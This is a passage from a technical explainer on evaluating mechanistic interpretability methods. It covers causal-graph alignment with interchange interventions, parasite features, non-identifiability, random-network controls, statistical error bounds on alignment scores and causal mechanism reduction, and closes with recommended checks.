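- In every layer, some setting of the activations produces each possible output.
- The network has room for the graph's variables in the order in which the graph computes them.
- The network solves the task.

The theorem covers swaps that take their values from actual inputs, as interchange interventions do.

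The rival graph for the small network, with $W_1$ = "$a$ or $c$" and $W_2$ = "$b$ or $c$", shows how such a map could work. The graph fails in versions A and B because several inputs share the same hidden values, which breaks the second condition. Suppose small multiples of $a$, $b$ and $c$ are added to the hidden units, too small to change any output but large enough to give each of the eight inputs its own pair of hidden values. A map can then store $W_1$ in one new coordinate and $W_2$ in the other, and add to each a tiny number that identifies the input.

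Swapping the first coordinate then gives 64 combinations, one for each base-source pair. In eight of them, the base and source are the same input, so the swap produces an ordinary activation. The map can turn the other 56 into any hidden values that give the output the graph predicts. The rival graph therefore predicts the output of every swap correctly, although the network works as it did before. The map does the computation, and the network only supplies hidden values that identify each input and a way to output 0 or 1.

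Sutter and colleagues tested how easily they could learn such maps in practice, using small reversible networks. On the task with two pairs of shapes, rotations gave the same pattern as in the original DAS study, with IIA much lower in the last hidden layer. The non-linear maps gave almost perfect IIA in every layer, so they no longer showed where the network makes the comparisons. Even in an untrained network, they gave an IIA of over 80% for the graph with both comparisons. IIA for the graph with the identity of the first shape stayed near 50%, probably because the maps were too small.

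They also tested Pythia, a family of language models with saved copies from throughout training, on the task with two names. Their graph had one variable for the order of the names. Only the two largest of the four model sizes learned the task, but the non-linear maps reached an IIA of 100% in untrained models of every size. The largest model, with 410 million parameters, began to learn the task at around step 3,000, but the most complex map had an IIA close to 100% at every step. IIA with a rotation rose along with the model's accuracy and came close to 100% only at the end of training.

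That last result suggests that the trained model stores the order of the names along a straight direction. The researchers share this intuition but say they can't justify it formally. A rotation sometimes scored higher than the model's own accuracy, so even a rotation may itself learn part of the task. The researchers see no principled way to decide how complex a map should be, and they point out that the same question about probes was argued over for years without being settled.

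However, the theorem proves only that a suitable map exists, not that anyone can learn one that works on new inputs. In the main experiments the maps did work on held-out prompts, so an ordinary held-out test isn't enough to catch the problem. But IIA was low when the test prompts contained only names absent from training. The alignment with the untrained version of Alpaca had failed on changed prompts in the same way.

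### Parasite features

A linear map can also make a false explanation appear correct. In *Parasite Features*, Sutter and colleagues invent a grammar rule in which masculine subjects take singular verbs and feminine subjects take plural ones, so "The man next to the counter" continues with "is" and "The woman next to the counter" with "are". A language model that produces correct English doesn't follow this rule. But if someone adds a neuron to one of its layers that is −1 for masculine subjects and +1 for feminine ones, and connects it to nothing, a linear map can make the invented rule appear to explain the model's behaviour, even though the model's outputs haven't changed.

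Let $g$ be the activation of the gender neuron and $n$ the activation along a direction that controls the verb, which is singular when $n$ is negative and plural when it is positive. Both phrases have singular subjects, so suppose $(g, n)$ is (−1, −1) for the man and (1, −1) for the woman. The map changes the coordinates to $g$ and $n - g$, which gives (−1, 0) for the man and (1, −2) for the woman. Copying the first coordinate from the woman to the man gives (1, 0). Converting back gives $g = 1$ and $n = 1$, so the verb becomes plural. This happens because the swap keeps $n - g$ fixed, so any change to $g$ changes $n$ by the same amount.

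In general, a swap of one coordinate under an invertible linear map has the form

$$h = h_b + w\, r^\top (h_s - h_b)$$

where $r$ is the direction from which the map reads the difference between source and base, and $w$ is the direction in which it writes that difference. In the example, $r = (1, 0)$ and $w = (1, 1)$. In a rotation, $r$ and $w$ are the same direction of length 1, which is much more restrictive. If this direction is at an angle $\theta$ to the gender axis, the swap raises $n$ by $2\cos\theta\sin\theta$. This is never more than 1, so $n$ can reach 0 but can't become positive. A rotation could do it if the gender signal were stronger.

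Sutter and colleagues prove that invertible linear maps can make this kind of connection under fairly general conditions. There must be a discriminative direction, along which the two classes of input lie beyond $\delta_{disc}$ on opposite sides of zero, and a steering direction, along which any activation beyond $\delta_{steer}$ on either side determines the output. The remaining condition is

$$\frac{\varepsilon_{gap}}{\varepsilon_{spread}} > \frac{\varepsilon_{max} + \delta_{steer}}{2\,\delta_{disc}}$$

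Here $\varepsilon_{gap}$ is the smallest distance between any activation and a steering threshold, $\varepsilon_{spread}$ is the largest difference within a class along the discriminative direction, and $\varepsilon_{max}$ is the largest activation along the steering direction. The inequality ensures that the map can amplify the difference between the classes enough to change the output, without amplifying differences within a class enough to change it. The discriminative and steering directions can be perpendicular and have unrelated meanings. A similar theorem holds for rotations, but the classes have to be further apart because a rotation can't amplify anything.

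The proof also requires the network to give the graph's answer on ordinary inputs, because a swap within a class leaves the output unchanged. The invented rule doesn't meet this requirement, since a normal model uses a singular verb for both phrases. Each prompt has several grammatical continuations, so the researchers tested the rule by measuring how far swaps shifted the odds between plural and singular verbs. They applied a rotation followed by a linear map on just two coordinates, and swapped one of those two. This had a clearly stronger effect than a rotation alone in Pythia-1b and a stronger effect in Qwen2-1.5b, but the two kinds of map did about equally well in GPT-2 Medium.

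### The carried digit

A high alignment score is more likely to mislead when the hypothesis is plausible. Nobody would seriously propose that gender controls verb number, but a network might well carry digits when it adds. To add 27 and 64, people carry a one from the units to the tens. The Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark includes a variable for this carry. If a researcher replaces its value with the one from 18 + 11, where nothing is carried, the network's answer should change from 91 to 81.

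Llama-3.1-8B gets over 99% of such sums right, but rotations fail to align the carry with its activations. The slightly richer map succeeds in layer 20, with at least 96.6% accuracy on new sums. These results might seem to show that Llama stores the carry in a form that a rotation can't isolate.

Sutter and colleagues give several reasons to doubt this. They moved activations around the plane of the map's two coordinates and recorded how the answers changed. Sums with and without a carry separated along one diagonal, but the answer changed by 10 only along the other. All the ordinary sums lay in a region where the answer didn't change. When they repeated this for genuine subject-verb agreement, singular and plural prompts lay in the regions that produced matching verbs.

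They also trained maps to use the carry to shift the answer by other amounts. Every amount from 1 to 9 worked at least 96.6% of the time. Correct addition doesn't involve adding 7 to an answer when there is a carry, so success with 10 is weak evidence that Llama uses this signal to add 10.

Finally, the researchers removed the two-dimensional subspace. Accuracy fell from 99.1% to 98.8%, while removing random subspaces of the same size left it at 99.12%, give or take 0.13 points. If Llama depended on this subspace for carrying, we would expect a much larger drop. The researchers caution that language models can compensate for missing parts, so a small drop is strong evidence that the subspace is unused but doesn't prove it. The drop is also somewhat larger than for a typical random subspace, so the subspace may play a small part.

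These results don't rule out that Llama carries, since it may represent the carry non-linearly or somewhere else. The definition of a parasite feature is also partly informal, because it requires the two directions to be "causally independent" and the researchers give only sufficient conditions for this. Gender and verb number are clearly unrelated in English, but the carry and the tens digit are related, so the case against this alignment rests on the experiments. The most convincing experimental result is the success with amounts from 1 to 9, because it doesn't depend on how well Llama compensates for damage.

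### Activations that the network never produces

A swap can put the network into a state that no input would cause. Grant and colleagues (2025) call such states divergent representations. According to Sutter and colleagues, Grant's group distinguishes harmless cases, which involve only directions that don't affect the rest of the network, from pernicious ones, which activate hidden pathways.

The swap along $v$ in the three-unit network does both. It sets $h_1$ to 3 while $h_3$ is 1, a combination that never normally occurs but has no effect on the output. It also sets $h_2$, which is otherwise always zero, to 2, and this changes the output. Comparing the swapped activations with ordinary ones would show both changes, but not which of them affects the output.

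This comparison can miss a parasite feature. In the gender example, the swap produces the state (1, 1), meaning feminine and plural. The model is in exactly this state when it processes "The women next to the counter", so the activations look normal even though they are wrong for the prompt. Sutter and colleagues make the general point that a swap may produce a state the model often reaches, but not from these inputs.

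### Several graphs can pass on the same network

*Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* showed that several different algorithms can align with the same network, so a perfect score for one of them doesn't rule out the others. This problem is called non-identifiability.

Suppose a network outputs 1 when an odd number of the bits $a$, $b$ and $c$ are 1, and one hidden layer stores the three bits in separate units. A researcher proposes a causal graph in which the network first works out whether $a$ and $b$ differ, then combines the result with $c$. They align the variable for whether $a$ and $b$ differ with the units for $a$ and $b$. Replacing the values of both units with those from another input gives the output that the graph predicts on all 64 pairs of inputs. But the graphs that start with $b$ and $c$, or with $a$ and $c$, also succeed on all 64. The three graphs describe different orders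 of computation, but at this layer the network hasn't combined any of the bits yet.

All three graphs are correct abstractions by the formal definition, but a researcher would be wrong to conclude that the network compares $a$ and $b$ first. In this case, swapping only the unit for $a$ would show that the aligned units hold two separate bits. Geiger and colleagues ran a similar check on BERT by searching inside an aligned variable for a simpler one.

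Non-identifiability and parasite features are separate problems. Even if only one alignment fits a network, it may still connect a signal to an output that the signal doesn't normally affect.

### Inputs that always vary together

Suppose a network that controls a heater receives readings $x_1$ and $x_2$ from two thermometers on the same wall, and the readings are always both 0 or both 1. The network copies $x_1$ into a hidden unit, turns on the heater when that unit is 1, and ignores $x_2$. A researcher proposes a graph in which $x_2$ determines a variable $H$ and $H$ determines the heater, then aligns $H$ with the hidden unit. The graph passes every test even though it uses the wrong thermometer, because it predicts the right output on both possible inputs and whenever the researcher sets the hidden unit to 0 or 1.

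The researcher could state that the graph is correct when $x_1 = x_2$. This would prevent wrong predictions, but it wouldn't tell an engineer which thermometer to replace, and people usually want an explanation of a mechanism for that kind of purpose.

Testing the network on $x_1 = 1$ and $x_2 = 0$ reveals the error, even if this input never occurs in use. The graph predicts that the heater will be off, but the network turns it on. Such a test is easy to construct with two bits but much harder with photographs or sentences, where there may be no realistic input with one feature but not the other. More generally, for any finite set of tested inputs, a second network could behave the same way on all of them and differently on the next one, so any claim about untested inputs depends on an assumption about how the network generalises.

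### Finding the inputs on which a graph holds

An intermediate IIA is hard to interpret, because it could mean that the graph is slightly wrong everywhere or exactly right on some inputs and useless on others. Li, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Bucketing the Good Apples*, propose a way to find out which:

1. Keep only the inputs that the network answers correctly.
2. Find a candidate alignment, for example with DAS.
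3. Link two inputs if swapping succeeds in both directions, and look for a large group in which at least 98% of pairs have a link. This group is a bucket.
4. Train a classifier to predict from an input's features whether it belongs in the bucket, and test it on new inputs.

The third step is a relaxed version of the clique measure from the 2021 study of BERT, in which examples were chosen only after the swaps. The classifier helps with this problem because it must predict in advance which new inputs the graph will describe.

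Li and colleagues first tried this on GPT-2, which they trained to compute the same logical function as the small network, "($o_1$ and $o_2$) or $o_3$". Each $o$ indicates whether two symbols in the prompt match or differ. They began with the output as the only variable. In layer 7, DAS found a site where this variable had an IIA of about 78%. The inputs fell into two buckets, depending on whether "$o_1$ and $o_2$" was true.

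The small network shows what probably happened in GPT-2. If we align the output with $h_2$, which holds only $c$, swaps succeed on 52 of 64 pairs, or 81%. They always succeed between inputs where "$a$ and $b$" is false, because the output then equals $c$. A separate search of GPT-2 found that the site does carry $o_3$. The researchers added "$o_1$ and $o_2$" to the graph as a new variable and repeated the procedure, which led them to $o_1$. They concluded that GPT-2 computes "($o_1$ and $o_2$) or $o_3$" and not the equivalent "($o_1$ or $o_3$) and ($o_2$ or $o_3$)", the counterpart of the rival graph.

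They next gave Gemma-2 lists of ten statements like "John fills a cup with beer" and a question such as "Who filled a cup?". They hypothesised that the model finds the answer by its position in the list. Only 24% of input pairs had a link, but the bucket contained mainly questions about the first three positions and the last one. A rule based on position alone selected new inputs with an IIA of 90%, and a classifier using sparse autoencoder features selected inputs with an IIA of 98%. Swaps between different positions should change the answer, so these scores are good evidence that the hypothesis holds near the ends of the list.

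The results for cities and their languages are weaker. In Llama-3.1-8B, a subspace trained to isolate a city's language from its country, continent and time zone had an IIA of only 14.3% on held-out data, but Li and colleagues found groups of English-speaking and Spanish-speaking cities with an IIA of about 98%. If two cities have the same language, swapping the language shouldn't change the output, so a subspace with no effect on the output would also score close to 100% within such a group. The same is true of the GPT-2 inputs where "$o_1$ and $o_2$" is true, since the output is then always 1. A group's score is informative only if the group includes swaps that should change the output.

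The method also needs someone to supply the task and a starting hypothesis. Li and colleagues tested it mostly on graphs with a single variable. With several variables, small errors add up, and large buckets may be hard to find.

### Checks to run on a high score

The following order starts with checks that can rule out an alignment before a researcher spends time on its details.

1. **Score the swaps that should change the output separately.** Compare the result with doing nothing, and do this again within any bucket.
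2. **Fit the same type of map to an untrained copy of the network.** If the score is still high, the map may be doing the computation.
3. **Fit it to a hypothesis that can't be true.** Using the carry to add 7 is a good example, because it keeps the input signal and changes only its supposed effect.
4. **Test new kinds of input without refitting.** Use new names or wording, and include inputs that separate variables which usually occur together.
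5. **Swap the whole component.** If this does much less than swapping one direction inside it, test separately the part of the direction that later layers read and the part they ignore. Use pairs that differ only in the variable of interest where possible.
6. **Compare swapped activations with ordinary ones.** Check that they are normal for an input with the new value of the variable and everything else unchanged, since a state can be common in general and still be wrong for the prompt.
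7. **Remove the aligned subspace and measure the damage.** Compare it with random subspaces of the same size. If there is little damage, look for other parts of the network that compensate before concluding that the subspace is unused.
8. **Try other graphs, and look for simpler variables inside the aligned dimensions.** If several graphs pass, report all of them.
9. **Find out where the remaining failures occur.** State the inputs on which the graph holds, and test that description on inputs that played no part in finding it.

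## Comparing the two kinds of explanation on the same network

An alignment and a causal summary can both describe a network correctly and still seem to conflict. In version B of the small network, the output is 1 whenever $u_1$ exceeds about 0.35, so a causal summary over the two hidden units has only one arrow to the output, from $u_1$. In an alignment, $V$ = "$a$ and $b$" instead lies along the direction $(u_1 + u_2)/\sqrt{2}$, which weights $u_1$ and $u_2$ equally even though $u_2$ has no effect on the output.

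For a full comparison, suppose the causal graph also has a variable $C$, which copies $c$ and is aligned with the direction $(u_1 - u_2)/\sqrt{2}$, and that the graph's output is "$V$ or $C$". The table shows how well each explanation predicts the output after swaps on all 64 base-source pairs.

| Part of version B overwritten | Causal summary over $u_1$ and $u_2$ | Causal graph with $V$ and $C$ |
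|---|---|---|
| $u_1$ | 64 correct | 32 correct, 32 without a prediction |
| $u_2$ | 64 correct | 32 correct, 32 without a prediction |
| The direction for $V$ | No variable for $V$ | 64 correct |

Neither explanation makes a wrong prediction, but each fails to cover some interventions directly. If the base is $a = b = c = 0$ and the source is $a = b = 1$, $c = 0$, overwriting $u_1$ gives $(u_1, u_2) = (0.71, 0)$, which is $h_1 = h_2 = 0.5$ in the old coordinates. No values of $V$ and $C$ match this state, so the alignment gives no prediction for it. The summary can predict the output after a swap of $V$ only if someone first works out the new values of $u_1$ and $u_2$.

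$V$ can matter at this layer even though its direction depends partly on a unit that doesn't affect the output. The network computes $h_1$ before the mixing step, and swapping along the direction for $V$ has the same effect as changing $h_1$ at that earlier step. The summary describes what the rest of the network uses from the layer, while the alignment describes an earlier result that the layer still carries.

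Which description is more useful depends on the task. To predict the output, $u_1$ alone is enough. But $u_1$ is above the threshold exactly when the output is 1, so the summary explains only the last step. An engineer who wants the network to ignore $a$ and $b$ but still respond to $c$ can set the coordinate for $V$ to zero, which leaves a network that outputs $c$ on all eight inputs. Holding $u_1$ at zero instead turns the output off for every input.

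The contrast comes partly from which variables the summary uses. The principal components of version B are $h_1$ and $h_2$, so a summary over components would have arrows from both. Someone could then look at the inputs that activate $h_1$ and see that it stands for "$a$ and $b$".

### What each approach needs and returns

| | Aligning a causal graph | Fitting a causal summary |
|---|---|---|
| What the researcher supplies | A graph, base-source pairs, places to search and the number of dimensions to swap | Inputs, a way to extract variables and usually some limits on the arrows |
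| What the method returns | A part of the network for each variable, and an IIA | A smaller causal model with probability tables or weights |
| Questions it can answer | Does the network use this variable, and where? What would this input give if the variable had another value? | Which extracted variables matter on average, and how do they combine? |
| What it can miss | Variables that nobody put in the graph, and other graphs that fit as well | Concepts that the extraction mixed together, and effects that averaging hides |
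| Evidence so far | Swaps inside many trained networks, though parasite features and flexible maps can also score well | Rankings, accuracy on ordinary inputs and user studies, with few tests on new interventions |

Sutter and colleagues note that researchers who use DAS treat a low loss as sufficient evidence for the graph. Feucht and colleagues define causal abstraction relative to a data set of input pairs, so the conclusion that the graph fits the network covers only the inputs in that data set.

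A search of preprints posted since June 2025 found no study that tests an alignment and a causal summary on the same network with the same interventions. The Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark compares methods for finding the variables of a given causal graph in a network, but it doesn't include methods that summarise a network without being given a graph.

### Designing a fair test

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* provides a common scale for such a test. For an explanation $e$ of a network $N$, it defines the expected error as

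$$L_\mu(e) = \mathbb{E}_{q \sim \mu}\left[D\big(q(N),\, S_e(q)\big)\right]$$

Here $q$ is a causal question, such as what the output would be after a given swap, and $\mu$ specifies how often each question comes up. The network's answer is $q(N)$, the explanation's answer is $S_e(q)$, and $D$ measures the difference between them. If all the questions are interchange interventions and $D$ is 1 when the answers differ and 0 when they match, then IIA equals $1 - L_\mu$. A causal summary can be scored on the same scale.

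Which explanation has the lower error can depend on the questions asked. Suppose we count a missing prediction as an error in version B. On questions about swapping $u_1$, the summary's error is 0 and the graph's is 0.5. On questions about swapping $V$, the summary's error is 1 and the graph's is 0. A fair test should include both kinds of question and report the share of missing predictions separately from the share of wrong ones.

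The questions also have to separate rival explanations. In an example from *The Dead Salmons*, a network copies its input $X$ into two units, $A$ and $B$, and outputs "$A$ or $B$". One popular test zeroes every unit that an explanation leaves out and checks whether the output stays correct. Explanations with only $A$, only $B$, or both all pass. Preferring the shortest explanation doesn't help, because $A$ and $B$ are interchangeable. But if the researcher sets $A$ to 1 when $X$ is 0, the network outputs 1, while the explanation with only $B$ predicts 0. Setting $B$ to 1 rules out the explanation with only $A$ in the same way. Adding questions can never make more explanations fit perfectly, so it's safer to ask too many than too few.

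With these points in mind, a fair test could run as follows:

1. Choose networks whose mechanism is known. InterpBench has some, but its creators trained them to pass swaps at chosen places, which may favour alignment methods. The test should therefore add networks that someone compiled or wired by hand.
2. Give the alignment method several graphs that all solve the task, including wrong ones such as the rival graph for the small network. If it receives only the true graph, it starts with most of the answer.
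3. Give both methods the same inputs and the same number of runs of the network.
4. Hold back a set of interventions, ask both methods to predict their results, and carry them out in the network itself. An intervention inside the fitted model alone, as in the score for Causal Concept Graphs, doesn't count.
5. Repeat the whole procedure on randomly initialised copies of the network.
6. Report error bounds on each score and on the difference between the two.

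### Comparing with randomly initialised networks

The title of *The Dead Salmons* refers to a 2009 study in which researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. A standard analysis found brain regions that seemed to respond, because it tested many regions without correcting for chance. Interpretability methods have a similar problem when they find an explanation in a network that has learned nothing.

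The proposed control is to run the same method on $B$ copies of the network with random weights. Let $T$ be the score on the trained network and $T_b$ the score on copy $b$. The p-value is

$$\hat{p} = \frac{1 + \text{number of copies with } T_b \geq T}{B + 1}$$

If the trained network is no different from the random copies, this value is 0.05 or lower at most 5% of the time. Suppose an alignment has an IIA of 95% and the researcher fits it to 20 random copies. Then $\hat{p}$ is 1/21 (about 0.048) if every copy scores lower, and 2/21 (about 0.095) if one copy scores 95% or higher.

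*The Dead Salmons* demonstrates the control on probes, with 100 random copies for each of three tasks. In one task, probes used BERT's activations to tell positive film reviews from negative ones. Probes on every layer did much better than guessing, but no layer was statistically distinguishable from the random copies. When the probes predicted parts of speech, only the middle layers beat the copies. Other layers may still contain this information, because much of it is already present in the vectors for individual words and remains after they pass through random layers.

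The third task was to predict the latitude and longitude of places from the activations of a small Pythia model. For comparison, the researchers kept the trained word vectors and randomised the layers above them. The word vectors alone explained about 45% of the variation in the coordinates. This fell to about 38% by the last random layer, and the last trained layer explained clearly more than the last random one. Training the layers therefore improved the predictions, but by less than a comparison with guessing would suggest.

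These experiments don't cover alignments or causal summaries. For an alignment, the control is easy to interpret. A random network can't do the task, so a graph of how to do it should fit badly. When Sutter's team got near-perfect alignments in untrained networks, this exposed a problem with their flexible maps. The main obstacle is computing time, because the search has to run again on every random copy. At the speeds in the PLOT experiments on Gemma-2, running DAS on every layer of 20 random copies would take about a week, or around eight hours if PLOT chose the layer first.

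A causal summary can score high on a random network without being wrong. The network still turns inputs into outputs by some rule, and a summary that predicts its response to interventions describes that rule correctly. The random-network control is more useful for testing the names of the concepts. If "head" matches labelled heads just as well in a random network, the match is little evidence of what the classifier learned. The fair test should therefore compare both predictive accuracy and the match between concepts and labels.

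Besides randomising every weight, a researcher can randomise a few layers, shuffle the labels or use a partly trained copy. A partly trained copy can show when a variable appeared during training.

### Putting error bounds on a score

Researchers usually estimate IIA from a sample of swaps but report it as a single number. *Certified Interventional Fidelity* adds an error bound. If a researcher decides in advance to run $n$ independent tests with scores between 0 and 1, then with probability at least $1 - \delta$ the average score is within

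$$\sqrt{\frac{\ln(2/\delta)}{2n}}$$

of its true value. For 95% confidence and 1,000 swaps, this is 4.3 percentage points. A bound of 5 points needs 738 swaps, and a bound of 1 point needs 18,445. The tests have to be independent, so running every pair of 1,000 inputs doesn't provide a million tests for this formula, because the pairs share inputs.

The formula also fails if the researcher checks the score repeatedly and stops when it looks good. A simple remedy is to divide the 5% risk of error among all possible stopping points, so that the bound holds at all of them. At 1,000 swaps, this widens the bound from 4.3 to 9.5 points.

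A method based on betting gives tighter bounds. For each possible value $m$ of the true average, imagine a gambler who starts with 1 unit of money and bets that the scores will differ from $m$. After scores $B_1, \dots, B_n$, the gambler has

$$K_n(m) = \prod_{t=1}^{n}\big(1 + \lambda_t (B_t - m)\big)$$

where $\lambda_t$ is a bet chosen before seeing $B_t$. If $m$ is the true average, the bets are fair, and the chance of ever reaching 20 units is at most 5%. The researcher can therefore rule out any $m$ for which the gambler reaches 20. When the scores hardly vary, wrong values of $m$ lose quickly and the remaining range becomes narrow.

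*Certified Interventional Fidelity* tests this on a network that recognises handwritten digits. It simplifies the network by keeping 256 of the 512 units in one layer, then swaps a random selection of the kept units in both the original and the simplified network. Fidelity is the share of swaps after which the two networks give the same answer.

| How the method simplifies the layer | Fidelity, each unit swapped with probability 0.5 | Fidelity, each unit swapped with probability 0.1 | Tests needed to certify 90% at probability 0.1 |
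|---|---|---|---|
| Removes the units that vary least | 69% | 99% | 64 |
| Merges units with linear formulas | 56% | 98% | 93 |
| Removes units at random | 52% | 95% | 249 |

With the simpler bound, the fastest of these certifications would have needed 1,141 tests instead of 64. The betting bound is also tighter when comparing two explanations on the same swaps. Linear merging and random removal differed by 3.3 points when each unit had a 50% chance of a swap. The margin of error on that difference is 6.7 points with the simpler bound, which is too wide to tell the two apart, and 1.6 points with the betting bound.

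The results for random removal show that a high certified fidelity is not evidence that the retained units are the important ones. If the swaps are mild, someone could remove half the units at random and still correctly certify a fidelity of at least 90%. In GPT-2, on the task of choosing between two names, a set of only three attention heads recovered at least 90% of the original preference, as did larger sets of up to 13. The bounds confirm that each set does well, but they don't show which one best describes the model. *Certified Interventional Fidelity* acknowledges that it certifies only the estimate of a chosen score, and that someone else has to show that the score measures the right thing.

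Searching over layers requires a further correction, unless the researcher tests the chosen layer on separate pairs. One option is to divide the 5% risk equally among the layers. For the 26 layers of Gemma-2, this raises the number of swaps per layer needed for a 5-point bound from 738 to 1,390.

The same framework lets a researcher test likely failures more often without biasing the score, by weighting each test to correct for how often the researcher chose that kind of test. In practice this brought little benefit. To show that a poor explanation had a fidelity below 70%, ordinary random sampling needed 88 tests in a typical run, and a sampler that learned from earlier failures needed 118. To certify a good explanation, random sampling needed 1,217 tests and the learning sampler needed 3,800.

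### What each kind of evidence can support

An error bound applies to the quantity the researcher measured, which may differ from the one in the paper's conclusion. Joshi and colleagues sort causal claims into three levels, using a language model's refusal of harmful requests as an example.

| Level | Evidence | What it supports | What it doesn't support |
|---|---|---|---|
| Associational | Some activations predict whether the model refuses | Refusal can be read from this layer | The layer produces the refusal |
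| Interventional | Replacing these activations changes how often the model refuses | This change affects refusal on the tested prompts | This is the only mechanism, or it works on new kinds of prompt |
| Counterfactual | On one prompt where the model complied, a particular change would have led to a refusal | The change would have worked in that case | It would work on other prompts |

They argue that evidence from one level can't by itself establish a claim at a higher one. In a pilot study of 186 claims from 50 interpretability papers, they found that readers could interpret about half as claiming more than the evidence supported, often because of words such as "encodes". However, the researchers assigned levels partly by the verbs in the claims, and a writer may use "encodes" loosely without intending a causal claim. The study therefore measures how papers word their claims more than whether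 their findings are false.

Joshi and colleagues consider counterfactual claims largely unverifiable without controlled supervision. That seems too pessimistic for claims about changing specified activations, because a researcher can rerun the network on exactly the same prompt with only those activations changed. Claims about concepts are harder to verify. To test what the model would have done had it considered a request harmless, the researcher has to know which change to the activations represents "harmless", and an alignment can be wrong about that.

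Alignments have an advantage over Bayesian causal models in that they can be tested on individual cases, while the models' probability tables give averages. A summary can also draw on several levels of evidence. In the 2018 summaries of image classifiers, interventions support the predictions about switching a concept off, but the predictions about switching it on are only associational.

In both approaches, finding that a change to one part of the network can change the output does not show that the part is necessary. In the network that outputs "$A$ or $B$", setting $A$ to 1 turns the output on when the input is 0. But when the input is 1, setting $A$ to 0 changes nothing, because $B$ keeps the output on. A researcher who ran only the first test could conclude that the network depends on $A$. Joshi and colleagues recommend testing in both directions, but even then another part may be able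 to do the same job.

### Replacing parts of the network with simpler rules

Asiaee (2026), in *Causal Mechanism Reduction*, proposes a method that shares features with both approaches. Like a causal summary, it starts from the network and needs no hypothesis. But its variables are units of the original network, so a researcher can test the resulting causal model with swaps, without learning an alignment map that might be flexible enough to do the computation itself.

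The method works on one layer at a time:

1. Run the network on sample inputs and score every unit by how much its removal would change the output.
2. Keep the units with the highest scores.
3. Replace each of the others with a constant, usually its average, or with a linear formula based on the units that remain.
4. Absorb these replacements into the next layer. If unit $j$ becomes the constant $c_j$ and has the outgoing weights $W_j$, adding $c_jW_j$ to the next layer's constant terms has the same effect as keeping the unit.
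5. Swap activations of the remaining units in both the original and the smaller network, and compare the outputs.

The main version of the method scores a unit by the variance of its activation multiplied by the squared size of its outgoing weights:

$$s_j = \mathrm{Var}(a_j)\,\|W_j\|^2$$

In version B, both units have a variance of about 0.22, so an older method that ranks units by variance alone can't distinguish them. The new method gives $u_2$ a score of zero because its outgoing weight is zero. It therefore removes $u_2$, and the smaller network is correct on all eight inputs.

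Version A computes the same function but has a different outcome. Its outgoing weights are equal and $h_1$ has the lower variance, so the method replaces $h_1$ with its average of 0.25. The resulting network outputs $c$, which is wrong when $a = b = 1$ and $c = 0$. The result therefore depends on how the network arranges information among its units.

Version B also shows why it's risky to shrink a network before searching it for a variable. Once $u_2$ is removed, no search of the remaining layer can recover "$a$ and $b$", because $u_1$ alone doesn't determine whether it is true. Yet the smaller network still gives the right output on every input and every swap of $u_1$.

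The score does stay the same under a simpler change, the rescaling of individual units. In a ReLU network, multiplying a unit's activation by any positive number and dividing its outgoing weights by the same number leaves the output unchanged. Asiaee did this to two image classifiers with random factors between 0.01 and 100, keeping half the units each time. The new score selected the same units before and after rescaling, while the sets selected by variance overlapped about as much as random ones. The new score's invariance follows from its formula, so the experiment mainly shows how badly ranking by variance can fail. Ordinary training may not produce such extreme differences in scale.

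Without the rescaling, the two rankings perform similarly. The table shows IIA for a small classifier of everyday images. IIA here is the share of swaps after which the smaller network gives the same answer as the original.

| Units kept | New score, constants | Variance only, constants | Linear formulas | Random choice of units |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 75% | 86% | 85% | 39% | 72% |
| 50% | 68% | 67% | 28% | 54% |
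| 25% | 48% | 46% | 22% | 38% |

The new score's lead over variance is too small to be statistically clear at the first two sizes. Linear formulas do worse than removing units at random, even though they include constants as a special case. Asiaee suggests they overfit the sample inputs. Scoring units separately is also a problem, because their effects interact. In a related version of the method, recalculating the scores partway through raised IIA from 58% to 61%.

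Accuracy after further training would not have shown any of these differences. Asiaee also removed up to three quarters of the units in one block of a small image transformer, then trained each reduced network for ten more rounds. Every method ended within 0.7 points of the original accuracy of 84.6%, and the best result, 85.3%, came from removing units at random. Further training also changes the remaining weights, so the retrained network is no longer a simplified version of the original computation.

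Another experiment used a network trained on a known logical function. The output is 1 when exactly one of the conditions "$x_1$ and $x_2$" and "$x_3$ or $x_4$" is true, and four other inputs have no effect. With 32 of the 64 units in one layer kept, the reduced network was right on essentially all test inputs and had an IIA of 93%. With 16 kept, its accuracy was 99% and its IIA 81%, slightly below the 83% for ranking by variance. Asiaee regards this as confirming that the method recovers the known structure. But these scores compare the reduced network with the trained one, so they don't show that any unit stands for "$x_1$ and $x_2$".

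Asiaee also proves a bound that connects the size of the changes to IIA. Suppose that after every swap, the original network's top answer leads the next by a margin of at least $\gamma$. Let $D$ be the average squared difference between the two networks' output scores. Then

$$\mathrm{IIA} \geq 1 - \frac{4D}{\gamma^2}$$

For example, with a margin of 2 and an average squared difference of 0.05, IIA is at least 95%. If some swaps leave two answers nearly tied, the general version of the bound has to subtract the share of such cases, because a tiny change can then alter the answer.

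The method produces a smaller network with a clear causal interpretation, but a person still has to work out what its variables mean. Half of a 256-unit layer is 128 unnamed variables, far too many for most people to reason about.

### Which approach suits which task

Alignment is the better choice when someone already suspects that a network uses a particular variable. For example, an auditor who wants to know whether a model uses a person's age can write a graph with that variable and check whether swaps change the model's decisions as predicted. A rotation is a good first map to try, and wrong graphs and random networks can serve as controls. If the swaps fail, the auditor should try other layers and directions before concluding that the model ignores age.

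When a researcher has no hypothesis, it makes more sense to start with a causal summary and treat its strongest arrows as suggestions. The researcher can turn each suggestion into a small graph and test it with swaps in the network. The swaps also test whether the concepts are named correctly. If the variable called "head" does represent heads, copying its value from a photograph with a visible head to one without should have the same effect as adding a head to the second photograph.

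How precisely a method has to isolate a variable depends on how the variable will be used. Joshi and colleagues note that a simple classifier only needs the classes to remain separable by a straight boundary, so many sets of variables would work. Steering a model towards a behaviour may need only a group of directions that contains the right concept. Editing one piece of knowledge without affecting others requires isolating the individual variable. In version B, $u_1$ is therefore enough for an alarm that signals when the output is on, but removing the influence of "$a$ and $b$" requires the rotated direction.

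Causal Mechanism Reduction suits someone who wants a smaller network and a measure of how much its behaviour has changed. Anyone who trains the smaller network further should repeat the swaps afterwards rather than rely on its accuracy. Neither swaps nor reduction is possible for a private model whose activations are unavailable, which leaves graphs learned from annotated inputs and outputs.

When a wrong explanation could do serious harm, it's worth building both an alignment and a summary and looking for interventions on which their predictions differ. Wherever they differ, at least one is wrong, and running the intervention in the network shows which.
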